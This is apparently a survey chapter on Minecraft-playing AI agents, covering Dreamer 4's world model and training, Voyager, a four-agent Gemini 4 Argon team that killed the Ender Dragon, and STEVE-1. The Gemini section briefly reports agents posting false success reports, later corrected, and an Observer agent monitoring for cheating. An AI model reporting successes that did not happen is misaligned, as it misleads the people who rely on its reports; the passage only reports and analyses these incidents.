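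In the first phase, the team trained a world model with 2 billion parameters. One part of it, the tokenizer, compresses each 640 × 360 image from 691,200 numbers to 8,192. The other part predicts the next compressed image from the earlier ones and the player's actions. It starts from random noise x₀ and turns it into a clean image x₁ in four passes. During training it sees mixtures of the two,

x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁,

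and learns to recover x₁. Many similar models learn to predict the difference x₁ − x₀ instead, but Hafner and colleagues found that this caused small errors that built up over long videos. Predicting the clean image directly cut the model's score from 124 to 57 on a measure of how much generated videos differ from real ones. The finished model generates 21 images a second on one graphics processor, just faster than the game runs.

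The second phase added a policy and a reward model, two small networks that take as input the world model's internal representation and one of 20 tasks, such as "mine log" or "craft furnace". The policy learned to predict the player's next actions, up to eight steps ahead, and the reward model learned to predict when the player would complete the task.

The team hid the task from the part of the model that predicts video, because it might otherwise have learned that a diamond tends to appear whenever the task is to mine one, whatever the agent does. They also trained the policy on clips in which the player completed a task, but trained video prediction on an ordinary sample of the recordings, since a simulator trained mainly on successes would make the game look too easy.

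In the third phase, the policy practised inside the world model. Each practice sequence began from a moment in the recordings, the world model generated what followed, and the reward model scored it. A critic estimated the return v from each situation, as in DreamerV3. The training algorithm then sorted the generated steps into a set D⁺, where the return was at least as high as the critic's estimate, and a set D⁻, where it was lower. The policy π minimised

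L = −(0.5/|D⁺|) Σ_D⁺ ln π(a | s) + (0.5/|D⁻|) Σ_D⁻ ln π(a | s) + 0.3 KL(π, π_prior),

with the KL term averaged over all N steps. The first term makes the better actions more likely and the second makes the worse ones less likely. The algorithm ignores how much better or worse an action was, so tasks with small returns get as much attention as tasks with large ones. Because it averages the two sets separately, ten good steps among 1,000 have as much total weight as the 990 bad ones.

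The last term penalises the policy for departing from π_prior, a frozen copy of the cloned policy. It runs in the opposite direction to VPT's KL penalty, so it most heavily penalises actions that people would almost never take. This suits a policy that trains in a simulator. If the world model wrongly predicted that hitting stone in some odd way produces iron, reinforcement learning would exploit the error and the policy would fail in the real game. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that a changed policy visits. Some robotics systems address this by adding the new policy's experience to the simulator's training data. Dreamer 4 couldn't do so without playing the game, so it had to stay close to behaviour that the recordings covered.

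### The offline diamond test

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 games of 60 minutes. All the agents used the native interface and started with nothing in a new world. All except VPT, which learned mainly from web video, trained on the contractors' recordings. This test is therefore the closest that work on diamond agents has come to a controlled comparison.

| Agent | Task input | Crafting table | Wooden pickaxe | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
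|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, early-game version | No | 4.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cloned from scratch | No | 63.8% | 33.8% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cloned from scratch | Yes | 93.5% | 86.5% | 53.8% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Cloned from Gemma 3 | Yes | 97.2% | 94.1% | 76.7% | 22.5% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Cloned on world-model features | Yes | 99.1% | 97.3% | 89.4% | 27.8% | 16.9% | 0.0% |
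| Dreamer 4 | Yes | 98.5% | 96.6% | 90.1% | 39.5% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Gemma 3 is a Google model already trained on large amounts of text and images. The agent "cloned on world-model features" is Dreamer 4 before the third phase, so the last two rows differ only in imagination training.

A rate of 0.7% means seven diamonds, so the true rate is plausibly between about 0.3% and 1.4%. The difference from zero is probably real, because if two agents were equally likely to find diamonds, one of them would find all seven less than 2% of the time.

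### What each ingredient added

The task input made the largest difference. Hafner and colleagues also tested a clone that used world-model features but no task input, which completes a two-by-two comparison.

| Item | Training | Without task input | With task input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | From scratch | 8.8% | 53.8% |
| Stone pickaxe | World-model features | 38.4% | 89.4% |
| Iron pickaxe | From scratch | 0.0% | 0.6% |
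| Iron pickaxe | World-model features | 0.1% | 16.9% |

During training, a task input removes most of a clone's uncertainty about the player's aim, and in the test it directs the policy to one step at a time. The size of the effect suggests that earlier clones could carry out many of the steps but did not reliably choose the right one. The clone with world-model features but no task input built a furnace in 28% of games but smelted an ingot in only 1.2%. Players often build furnaces, so a policy can learn to build them without connecting them to iron. With a task input, the rates were 51% for furnaces and 28% for ingots.

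The success rate for iron pickaxes was below 1% with either the task input or the world model alone, and 17% with both. To make an iron pickaxe, the agent must carry out a long series of steps well and in the right order, so a weakness in either execution or ordering would explain the failures.

Learning to predict video raised the rate for iron pickaxes from 0.6% to 16.9%, which fits DreamerV3's dependence on reconstructing images. But some of the improvement may come from the additional video, because the world model trained on all the recordings, while the clone trained from scratch trained only on clips in which players completed a task.

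Pretraining on text and images raised the same rate from 0.6% to 11.2%. Hafner and colleagues conclude that world-model features are better for cloning than Gemma 3's, even though Gemma 3 was trained with far more data and computing power. But the world model had specialised in Minecraft, so the comparison is between general and game-specific knowledge as well as between language and video. The test also made little use of anything Gemma 3 had learned from text about Minecraft. The most useful part of that knowledge would probably be the order of the steps, which the task inputs already supplied.

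Imagination training helped most with the hardest items. It made no real difference to stone pickaxes, but it multiplied the rate for iron ingots by 1.4 and the rate for iron pickaxes by 1.7. Part of the explanation is that the clone already made a stone pickaxe in 89% of games, so there was little room to improve. Gains at successive steps also multiply:

| Step | Before imagination training | After |
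|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe to iron ore | 70% | 74% |
| Iron ore to ingot | 44% | 59% |
| Ingot to iron pickaxe | 61% | 73% |

Each of these rates is an item's success rate divided by the success rate of the item before it. The three improvements multiply to about 1.7, which accounts for the whole gain in iron pickaxes.

The later steps also improved more than the first one, probably because Dreamer 4 could practise them from the beginning of the third phase. It could start from a recording of someone standing at a furnace with iron ore, whereas VPT and DreamerV3 had to play their way to a furnace before they could practise smelting. This early practice probably also avoids much of the forgetting that hampered VPT, as rehearsal did for the NetHack agents.

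It is less clear whether imagination training improved the final search for a diamond. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven of the 290 games in which it made an iron pickaxe, and the clone found none in 169 such games. If both were equally good at the search, there would be about a 4% chance that all seven successes were Dreamer 4's, so this is modest evidence that the training improved the search as well as the number of pickaxes made.

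The policy also became faster, making an iron pickaxe after an average of 13.3 minutes instead of 17.0. That left about 47 minutes to find a diamond, so lack of time can't explain most of the failures.

### A plan written in advance

For the test, Hafner and colleagues wrote the agent a fixed sequence of 25 prompts, so it didn't decide for itself which task to do next. The sequence begins with mining 10 logs, crafting 20 planks, and crafting and placing a table. Each prompt has a set number of repetitions except the last, "mine diamond", which has no limit.

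The sequence contains detailed knowledge of the game. It specifies three pieces of iron ore, eight more cobblestones for the furnace, three ingots and two sticks. It also includes making a new crafting table before the stone pickaxe and another before the furnace, so the agent doesn't have to find its way back to the first one.

The agent still had to find each material and operate the menus, and the prompts leave out some necessary steps, such as placing the furnace and finding fuel. The policy had to have learned to do both when smelting an ingot.

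A fixed sequence of prompts can't adjust after a setback. If Dreamer 4 died and lost its tools while looking for a diamond, the prompt would still be "mine diamond", even though the agent would need to start again by collecting a log. Some of the 283 games in which it had an iron pickaxe but found no diamond may have ended this way. The 29% and 0.7% therefore measure a learned policy combined with a human plan, which matters when judging whether the agent itself pursued the diamond.

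### A hundred times less data?

Hafner and colleagues say on their project page that Dreamer 4 outperformed VPT's offline agent with 100 times less data. They compare Dreamer 4's 2,541 hours with the 270,000 hours of web video that Baker and colleagues collected. But VPT's policy trained on only the roughly 70,000 hours left after filtering, about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4 used.

VPT used fewer recordings that include the player's actions, however. It trained its inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of them, about a quarter less than Dreamer 4 used. These recordings are expensive, while web video is nearly free. At the $20 an hour that Baker and colleagues paid contractors, Dreamer 4's dataset would cost around $50,000. Dreamer 4 learned much more from each hour of video, but its video also came with exact actions and showed some players trying to get diamonds.

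The choice of baseline also exaggerates the gap a little. Hafner and colleagues tested the version of VPT trained further on early-game video but not the one trained further on house building, although Baker and colleagues had published its weights. The house-building version made wooden and stone tools. Including it would have narrowed the gap for the early items but probably wouldn't have changed the result for iron pickaxes, which it was not reported to make.

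The "cloned from scratch" agent without a task input is a fairer comparison with VPT, because neither receives instructions. It made a crafting table in 64% of games, against VPT's 5%, so much of the improvement over VPT came before a world model was used. Accurate action labels, more relevant recordings and sharper images (VPT's were only 128 × 128 pixels) may all have contributed, but the test doesn't separate their effects.

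### How many action labels the world model needs

A separate experiment suggests that a world model could be trained with far fewer action labels. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of the model on all the video but supplied the players' actions for only some of the hours. They measured how accurately each version predicted the next 16 frames when given the actions, on a scale from 0% for a model trained with no actions to 100% for one trained with all of them.

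| Hours with actions | Pixel accuracy (PSNR) | Structural similarity (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |

The model can learn most of what it needs from unlabelled video, such as what trees look like and how a block breaks. It needs action labels only to connect changes on screen to particular keys and mouse movements. This is presumably also why VPT's inverse dynamics model needed only about 100 hours of labelled video.

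The connection carried over to regions where the model had no action data. The team supplied actions only for the Overworld, where players begin, and not for the Nether or the End, which look very different. In those two regions the model reached 76% on pixel accuracy and 80% on structural similarity. It did need video of them, since a model trained only on the Overworld generated poor images of the Nether.

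These tests cover 0.8 seconds of play and measure prediction, not success in the game. The agent that found diamonds had action labels for all its recordings, and its cloned policy learned directly from those labels. An agent with only 100 labelled hours would need another way to get a competent starting policy, such as labelling the remaining video with an inverse dynamics model, as VPT did.

### Less than ten seconds of memory

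Dreamer 4's world model can use the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds, which is at least six times as much as the earlier Minecraft world models that the team compared it with. In one test, a person tried 16 short tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside each model. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and five in Oasis, the best of the others. Oasis tended to fill the scene with large structures after the player had placed a few blocks.

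The memory is still very short for a diamond search, which often takes a person more than 10,000 actions, or over eight minutes. Once a tunnel has been out of view for ten seconds, the world model has no record of it and has to generate that area from scratch. An agent can learn to dig and smelt in such a simulator, but it is a poor way to learn to explore systematically or return to a distant place. The generated inventory is also unreliable, because items are sometimes unclear or change over time.

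These limits probably help to explain why Dreamer 4 found a diamond in only about 2% of the games in which it had an iron pickaxe. After reinforcement learning in the real game, VPT found one in roughly a quarter of such games, within ten minutes and with an even shorter memory. VPT had the equivalent of 22 years of practice in a world that stayed consistent, and it seems to have learned something about searching that Dreamer 4 could not learn from its simulator. But the agents also differed in other ways, including their rewards.

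### Follow-up work in 2026

Other developers have begun to reproduce the world model but haven't yet published a reproduction of the agent. Noqta's *OpenDreamer* (2026) describes an open version released in July 2026 without the cloning and reinforcement learning stages, and *Dreamer-MC* provides only code for generating video.

A new system called Mirror has overtaken Dreamer 4 at finding diamonds offline. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, report that Mirror obtains diamonds nearly eight times as often, which would be a little over 5% of games. Mirror reverses the order of the decisions. Dreamer 4's policy chooses an action and its world model predicts the next frame. Mirror first generates the frame that an expert would see next, and then an inverse dynamics model works out which action would produce it. In terms of the frames o, the action a and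 the task l, the two approaches split the same probability differently:

p(oₜ₊₁, aₜ | o≤ₜ, l) = p(oₜ₊₁ | o≤ₜ, l) p(aₜ | o≤ₜ, oₜ₊₁) = p(oₜ₊₁ | o≤ₜ, aₜ) π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l).

Mirror uses the middle expression and Dreamer 4 uses the last. Mirror learns what to do next as part of learning to predict video, so it can learn this from video without action labels. Only the inverse dynamics model needs action labels, and it does the same thing for every task.

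Mirror's result suggests that an agent trained offline can get diamonds without imagination training if it has a strong enough model of what players do. It doesn't show that Mirror's approach is better in itself, because its video planner has 14 billion parameters and builds on Cosmos3, a large NVIDIA video model, while Dreamer 4's world model has 2 billion and was trained from scratch.

Ryu and colleagues also trained a version with no action labels and no rewards. Its inverse dynamics model started from random weights and learned from the agent's play in the real game. The agent tried to follow the video plan, added random noise to its actions, and recorded which actions produced which changes on the screen. When it failed at a step, the planner kept proposing the same step until the noise produced the right action. This agent made an iron pickaxe on the native interface, where VPT's randomly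 initialised agent had rarely collected even a log. It began with no knowledge of the controls, but its planner had already learned from nearly 3,000 hours of Minecraft video what a player would do next.

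## Language models that play by writing programs: Voyager and the Gemini 4 team

A language model can play Minecraft without training in the game if it can act by writing programs. Voyager used GPT-4 this way in 2023 and sometimes made diamond tools. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that four agents running on its Gemini 4 Argon model had killed the Ender Dragon after 27 hours of play. Both systems relied on a software library that handles movement and crafting, and on a model that had already learned a lot about Minecraft from text.

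### How Voyager works

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager, an agent that uses GPT-4 without changing its weights. It stores what it learns from playing as text, in a record of the tasks it has completed or failed and a library of working programs.

GPT-4 starts each cycle by proposing a task, such as mining three logs. Its prompt includes a standing aim, to "discover as many diverse things as possible", along with the agent's inventory, surroundings and past results. The task should be new but not too hard. The prompt also rules out building tasks, because this version of GPT-4 could read only text and couldn't see what it had built. *VoyagerVision* (2025) points out that this left Voyager concentrating on collecting resources.

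GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript program for the task, and Voyager runs it. The game returns messages, for example that the agent needs two more planks to make sticks, and the code interpreter reports errors. One program tried to craft an "acacia axe", which doesn't exist. After reading the error, GPT-4 rewrote the program to craft a wooden axe. A separate copy of GPT-4 checks whether the agent has completed the task and, if not, suggests a correction. After four failed attempts, Voyager moves on to another task, though it can retry the failed one later.

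Voyager stores each successful program with a short description. It converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a new task, it looks up the five stored programs with the most similar descriptions and adds them to the prompt so that GPT-4 can reuse them. The five included the relevant program in 96.5% of 309 trials.

The library also reduces the catastrophic forgetting that hampered VPT, because adding a program leaves the older ones as they were.

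### Voyager's results

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, three general methods for turning a language model into an agent, which they adapted to Minecraft themselves. They ran each method three times, for up to 160 rounds of prompting per run. The table gives the average number of rounds before the agent made its first tool of each kind.

| Method | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
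|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Reflexion | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |

Voyager also found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other methods, and travelled 2.3 times as far. The run that reached diamond tools made a diamond sword, not a pickaxe.

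Voyager seems to have done better than the three rival methods largely because it repeatedly prompted GPT-4 for one suitable next step. The rivals all received the same broad instruction to explore and get as many items as possible. Knowledge of the game can't explain Voyager's lead over AutoGPT, which also used GPT-4 to plan. ReAct ended one run with only bamboo, dirt, sand and wheat seeds, although GPT-4 could surely have explained how to make a wooden pickaxe if asked.

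Wang and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of Voyager:

| Change | Effect on the number of different items found |
|---|---|
| Choose tasks at random | 93% fewer |
| Remove the check for success | 73% fewer |
| Write code with GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 | GPT-4 found 5.7 times as many |
| Remove the skill library | Progress levelled off later in the run |

Random tasks did so badly because many items require others first. The team also tried a fixed list of ten tasks, from three logs to a diamond, but the agent again found fewer items than when GPT-4 chose the tasks. That comparison is a little unfair because the list was designed to lead to a diamond, while the test counted how many different items the agent found.

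In a second experiment, the team gave Voyager specific goals. They emptied its inventory, put it in a new world, and had GPT-4 break each goal into steps. Voyager made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, after an average of 19 rounds. Without the skill library, it succeeded twice, and those two attempts took an average of 36 rounds.

Without the library, Voyager never made a diamond tool in 160 rounds of open-ended exploration, but it made a diamond pickaxe within 50 rounds in two of three attempts when that was the goal. It probably did better because it was told the goal, much as a task input greatly improved the cloned policies in the Dreamer 4 test. These results are only suggestive because each condition had just three runs, and an agent that succeeds half the time would succeed in all three one time in eight.

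GPT-4's knowledge of the game was also unreliable. The model sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which the game did not have at the time, or tried to burn cobblestone as fuel. The check for success was sometimes wrong too. For example, it did not treat a piece of string as evidence that the agent had killed a spider.

### What the library supplies and what text supplies

Mineflayer handles many of the tasks that earlier agents failed at. PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer* documentation lists crafting, digging, inventory management, physics, and tracking of nearby creatures among its features. A program can also look up the location of the nearest block of any type in milliseconds.

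An add-on plans routes with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each position n a score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g is the cost of reaching n from the start and h is an estimate of the remaining cost to the destination. It repeatedly explores the position with the lowest score until it finds a route. The language model only has to name a destination.

Wang and colleagues added helper functions on top of Mineflayer. GPT-4 could collect a log with one call to `mineBlock`, which finds a suitable block, walks to it, breaks it and picks up the result. VPT's random agent almost never collected a log through the native interface. Other helpers smelted ore, killed animals and took items from chests. The team prompted GPT-4 to use these functions instead of Mineflayer's lower-level commands.

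The library may help most in the diamond task by finding ore through solid rock. Voyager's programs could search for blocks up to 32 blocks away, so a Mineflayer agent only has to get within range of a diamond. A sphere of that radius holds about 137,000 blocks, and a human player underground would see almost none of them. This matters because Dreamer 4 rarely found a diamond even when it had an iron pickaxe.

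The language model has to supply the strategy, because Mineflayer can craft an iron pickaxe on request but can't decide whether the agent needs one. GPT-4 learned strategy from text in which players explain which tools to make, where to find ores and how to fight each monster. Voyager could also look up pages from a Minecraft wiki, but Wang and colleagues considered this optional because even GPT-3.5 had learned a lot about the game.

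GPT-4 learned many recipes from text, but Mineflayer also stores them, and Voyager's error messages list missing ingredients, so the agent could recover without experimenting when GPT-4 got a recipe wrong. DreamerV3 had to discover through play that an iron pickaxe takes three ingots.

### Four agents and one instruction

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave their agents the standard Mineflayer library and its route-planning add-on, but no helper functions, list of tasks or advice about the game. The four players, named janesick, gyldenia, auratian and bulicame, were copies of a general-purpose coding agent. Their goal was to defeat the Ender Dragon by any means within the rules, and they had to decide for themselves how to share the work.

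The agents started with nothing in a randomly generated world on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage than on higher settings. Each agent wrote a short program, read the text it returned, and wrote another. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds. An agent had a program running about 40% of the time, and its character otherwise stood idle while the model read results and wrote code.

The agents also had general instructions, not specific to Minecraft, to check the results of their actions, build reusable tools, report honestly and record lessons in a shared memory. When an agent's working context grew too long, its software compressed the context, so the agent had to save anything important in its notes. A fifth agent, the Observer, did not play but watched for cheating and false reports.

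| Time since first program | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | janesick proposes a division of labour |
| 1 hour 42 minutes | The team opens a portal to the Nether, a dangerous underworld |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | The team has 15 ender pearls |
| 10 hours 46 minutes | janesick locates the stronghold, which holds the portal to the dragon |
| 13 hours 17 minutes | The team activates that portal |
| About 21 hours | auratian explains why the dragon keeps recovering its health |
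| 26 hours 35 minutes | The team destroys the last healing crystal |
| 27 hours 14 minutes | bulicame kills the dragon |

The team had iron tools and diamonds within two hours, so getting diamonds, the task researchers had worked on since 2019, was an early step. The team spent most of its time on the Nether and the dragon.

### Dividing the work and sharing what they learned

The agents settled into roles within the first 15 minutes. janesick proposed a plan in the game's chat, and auratian answered with a different one less than a minute later. gyldenia then looked for food and supplies, bulicame mined for diamonds, janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared the Nether portal. The roles shifted later, when gyldenia, for instance, destroyed six of the dragon's ten healing crystals.

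To reach the dragon, the team needed twelve Eyes of Ender, each made from an ender pearl and blaze powder. Pearls come from Endermen, tall creatures that teleport towards a player who looks at them. Three agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high, which Endermen are too tall to enter, and attacked from inside. Blaze powder was harder to bring home. janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions, and a fireball from a flying monster destroyed another pile of items. auratian posted a rule for avoiding this, and two minutes later janesick posted the cause and a fix.

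An Eye of Ender, when thrown, flies towards the nearest stronghold. janesick threw two from different places and recorded their positions every 50 milliseconds. If the throws started at p₁ and p₂ and flew in directions u₁ and u₂, the stronghold should be where the two lines meet:

p₁ + t₁u₁ = p₂ + t₂u₂.

The two horizontal coordinates give two equations, enough to solve for the distances t₁ and t₂. janesick's program placed the stronghold 1.3 kilometres from the team's base village, and the estimated position was only 43 metres from the portal room.

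The agents avoided repeating some mistakes by sharing notes. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function and explained how to avoid it. All four agents later used a helper function with the fix, and that function appears in 655 of the team's 2,783 programs. Code that made old programs stop after they ran out of time appears in 1,519. The agents wrote 42 helper functions that stayed available between programs. These resemble Voyager's skill library, except that nobody had designed a library for storing and retrieving skills in Minecraft.

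The agents also corrected false reports. One of auratian's programs announced a success that hadn't happened, and two minutes later auratian retracted it, explaining that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch". When janesick burned to death and one second later reported returning with twelve portions of blaze powder, gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

### 605 deaths

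The players died 605 times before they won, about once every 2.7 minutes across the team. Monsters caused most of the deaths, and the dragon alone caused 69. Players dropped everything they were carrying when they died, whereas Voyager's agent kept its inventory. About 22% of the programs ended in an error.

The most serious loss came on the way to the stronghold, when auratian drowned and dropped all twelve Eyes of Ender. Dropped items disappear after a few minutes. bulicame was eight metres away. janesick and auratian sent it the exact location of the eyes and the time they would disappear, and it collected all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare.

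The fight with the dragon took nearly 14 hours. The agents used Mineflayer to read the dragon's internal state, including a number identifying its current behaviour, and wrote rules such as approaching the dragon only when it perched. When the dragon got stuck, all four players deliberately jumped into the void. They came back to life in their beds in the ordinary world, which left the dragon's world empty and reset the dragon.

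About 21 hours in, auratian explained that crystals on top of tall pillars were healing the dragon. The agents could reach them without a pickaxe by stacking dirt beneath themselves to climb beside each pillar. They could then hit the crystal and dig back down by hand. The team then destroyed all ten crystals in four hours and 40 minutes.

Players commonly know what the crystals do, and Gemini 4 Argon almost certainly learned this from text. Yet auratian's message came more than seven hours after the portal opened. The agents may have known about the crystals earlier and been unable to reach them, but the delay suggests that a model can know a strategy without using it when it is needed.

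### How much the run establishes

The game server's log records the win, along with every program and chat message, and shows that none of the programs used a server command to cheat. Neither the Observer nor the researchers, who reviewed a sample of the logs, found any attempt to exploit the evaluation.

However, Faldor and colleagues report only one run. They say it was their first, so they didn't pick it out from among failed attempts, but they can't tell how often the team would succeed. The server also restarted six times, each time from a recent save. There was no single-agent run for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much the teamwork helped.

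Faldor and colleagues also stress that Mineflayer gives the agents information a human player lacks, and that playing from the screen with a mouse and keyboard remains much harder. The agents had a web search tool, but it seems unlikely that they used it to look up a guide, since none of their programs contacted a website and no website is mentioned in the chat or the Observer's report.

Two hobby projects had reported killing the dragon shortly before. In one, a single agent running on Claude Opus 5 won on Normal difficulty in September 2026, using 37 ready-made tools for playing the game. The other used a world chosen for its convenient layout, with hostile monsters turned off. As far as Faldor and colleagues know, DeepMind's run is therefore the first in which agents killed the dragon without game-specific tools beyond Mineflayer or a world scouted in advance. The four players' use of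 the model up to the win cost about $520 at list prices.

### Signs of a goal

Voyager shows only limited persistence. It gives up on a task after four attempts, and it keeps exploring because an ordinary program loop keeps asking GPT-4 for new tasks. Its general aim is also so broad that almost any new item counts as progress. Voyager recovers well from failed programs, but it keeps its inventory after death, so it is never tested on the harder problem of recovering lost items. The clearest sign of goal-directedness is that it changes how it pursues a task, for example by rewriting a program when it learns that it is short of planks.

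The Gemini team kept one goal for more than a day, through long periods without visible progress. This persistence came partly from the design, because the objective stayed in each agent's instructions and the agents could reread their notes. VPT, by contrast, had only about six seconds of memory and whatever training had built into its weights. Still, written instructions don't guarantee persistence, and the agents had many chances to drift into gathering supplies or to declare success early.

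Their recoveries are better evidence of a goal than anything the earlier agents did. After losing the Eyes of Ender, the team worked out where the eyes were and how long they would last, and sent the nearest player to get them. An agent following a fixed routine would have started gathering materials again. The recovery preserved 13 hours of progress, which mattered only because the team needed the eyes to open the End portal.

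The agents also changed their methods within a single game, while the model's weights stayed fixed. Some of the new methods weren't original. Human players also jump into the void to get home quickly, for example, and the model may have remembered such methods from text. But it still had to recognise when each one would help. Dying is normally a setback, but the agents chose it when it helped them kill the dragon.

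The players' behaviour after the win also suggests that they were pursuing a goal. They ran 2,783 programs before the win but only 56 afterwards, although the session continued for about a day. An agent that played out of habit would probably have kept mining and crafting. This evidence concerns the whole system of model, instructions and shared notes, and it doesn't establish that the neural network itself contains a lasting representation of the goal.

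### The models had already learned from reward

Neither system received any reward for its play in Minecraft, but their language models had been through reinforcement learning beforehand, so their success may not come entirely from pretraining on text.

GPT-4's training included reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models (2025)* describes the usual procedure and lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the models that benefited from it. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning then makes highly rated answers more likely. A common form of the objective is to maximise

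E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref),

where r is the predicted rating of answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen earlier version, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term has the same purpose as in VPT. The reward here has nothing to do with diamonds, but it teaches the model to follow instructions, and Voyager depends on GPT-4 following long and detailed ones.

Since about 2024, developers have also trained language models by reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems, where a program can check the answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. A model trained this way may get a reward for writing code that passes a set of tests, which encourages it to find errors and try again. The Gemini agents had to find errors and try again hundreds of times in Minecraft. Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* as suited to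 real-world coding, office work and cyber defence, so it very probably had this kind of training. Faldor and colleagues don't describe the training, and their run can't show how much it contributed to the agents' persistence.

Voyager's comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 doesn't separate the effects of pretraining and later training either, because the two models differed in both. The team also used GPT-3.5 only to write code, while GPT-4 still chose tasks and checked results.

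A better experiment would compare two versions of one model, from before and after reinforcement learning, in the same game with the same library. The earlier version would need some training on example answers, or it might fail because it couldn't follow the prompt. Researchers could also change a few recipes so that what players have written about them would be wrong. If both versions knew the usual strategy but only the later one kept revising it when it failed, that would suggest that the plan came from pretraining on text and the persistence from reinforcement learning.

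## Policies that take instructions: following a goal and having one

VPT's imitator does what players usually do next, so it can't be given a particular goal. Several teams have made such imitators steerable by adding an input that describes the desired outcome. The resulting policies follow short instructions well, but they seem to pursue a goal only while it remains in the input. This raises the question of whether following a goal differs from having one, and how to test for the difference experimentally.

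### Relabelling play by its outcome

To learn to follow instructions, a policy would normally need recordings labelled with the player's goals, and such recordings are expensive to make. Hindsight relabelling avoids most of this expense by treating whatever happened later in a recording as the player's goal. If a stretch of play ends with the player chopping a tree, it becomes an example of how to chop a tree, even if the player had set out to find a cave.

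Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, used this method to turn VPT into an agent that takes instructions. They describe outcomes with MineCLIP, an earlier model trained on Minecraft videos and their captions. It converts both short clips and sentences into embeddings, and a clip and a sentence that match get similar ones. The team relabels each recording as follows:

1. Start at the first frame and jump ahead by a random number of frames, from 15 to 200 (0.75 to 10 seconds).
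2. Convert the 16 frames that end there into an embedding z.
3. Attach z, as the goal, to every frame in the stretch just skipped.
4. Repeat from the new position until the recording ends.

VPT is then trained further to minimise −log p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, z₁, …, zₜ), which is behavioural cloning with the goal as an extra input. Because the goal changes every few seconds, the policy is also trained constantly to switch goals.

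A second, small network converts the embedding of a written instruction into the embedding of a clip that would fulfil it. Its training data started with 2,000 instructions that people had matched to clips totalling less than half an hour of play. The whole project used about a month of recorded play and $60 of computing, not counting the far larger cost of training VPT and MineCLIP.

Most of STEVE-1's skill comes from VPT. When Lifshitz and colleagues started from random weights instead of VPT's, the agent learned to collect dirt fairly well but couldn't find and chop down trees. The version of VPT that had already been trained with reinforcement learning was the best starting point.

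Later work has relabelled play with sentences instead of clips. In *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model reads a log of play in Crafter and lists the instructions the agent happened to fulfil. Some are simple, such as "collect stone", and others state a purpose, such as "Make tools for collecting the iron". Relabelling can therefore attach a purpose to play that had none, since an agent that made a stone pickaxe by chance could also receive the second label.

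### Making the policy listen

Even with a goal in its input, STEVE-1 often ignored it and did what players usually do. Bayes' rule shows why. A policy trained on relabelled play learns

p(a | o, z) = p(a | o) p(z | o, a) / p(z | o),

where p(a | o) is how often players take action a in that situation, and p(z | o, a) is how likely the outcome z is to follow. If an action is rare among players, the policy will seldom choose it unless it makes the outcome much more likely.

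Lifshitz and colleagues corrected for this with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. During training, they hid the goal 10% of the time, so the same network also learned to act without one. At each step of play, they run the network with and without the goal and combine its scores for each action:

score = (1 + λ) × score with goal − λ × score without goal.

The scores are log probabilities, up to a constant, so the combined policy is proportional to p(a | o) p(z | o, a)^(1+λ). Guidance therefore multiplies the influence of the goal by 1 + λ and leaves the influence of players' habits unchanged.

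Suppose the agent can either dig or walk on. It digs 10% of the time without a goal and 30% of the time when the goal is to get dirt. Guidance with λ = 5 would raise the 30% to 99.7%. If the goal did not change the agent's probability of digging, guidance would leave it at 10%.

The agent did best with λ between about 5 and 7, collecting 15 times as much wood and 7.5 times as much dirt as it did without guidance. It did worse at higher values, perhaps because guidance also magnifies small errors in the scores.

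### Short tasks and chained prompts

STEVE-1 reliably completed 12 of 13 early-game tasks. Eleven of them, such as chopping a tree or digging a hole, take a single step and less than two and a half minutes. With the relevant text instruction, the agent collected 75 times as much dirt, 22 times as many seeds and 4.9 times as much wood as VPT did with no instruction.

The other two tasks were building a tower and making wooden planks. When the team gave STEVE-1 only the final goal, it almost never succeeded. When they chained two prompts, telling it first to gather the materials and then, after a fixed number of steps, to use them, it built a tower in 50% of games and made planks in 70%.

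The need for chaining suggests that STEVE-1, when told to make planks, rarely gathers logs first on its own. This is unsurprising, since none of its training goals was more than ten seconds away. Lifshitz and colleagues tried goals up to 20 seconds away, but performance fell, probably because actions are less related to what happens that much later. In one partial exception, an agent told only to build a tower began, with enough training, to gather logs and build a small one. The team thinks this happened because the goal clip showed a tower made of logs.

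STEVE-1 also tends to follow goals loosely. If the goal is a clip of someone punching a cow, it may punch whatever animal is nearest. This is a mistake if there is a cow nearby, but it can be useful when the exact target isn't available.

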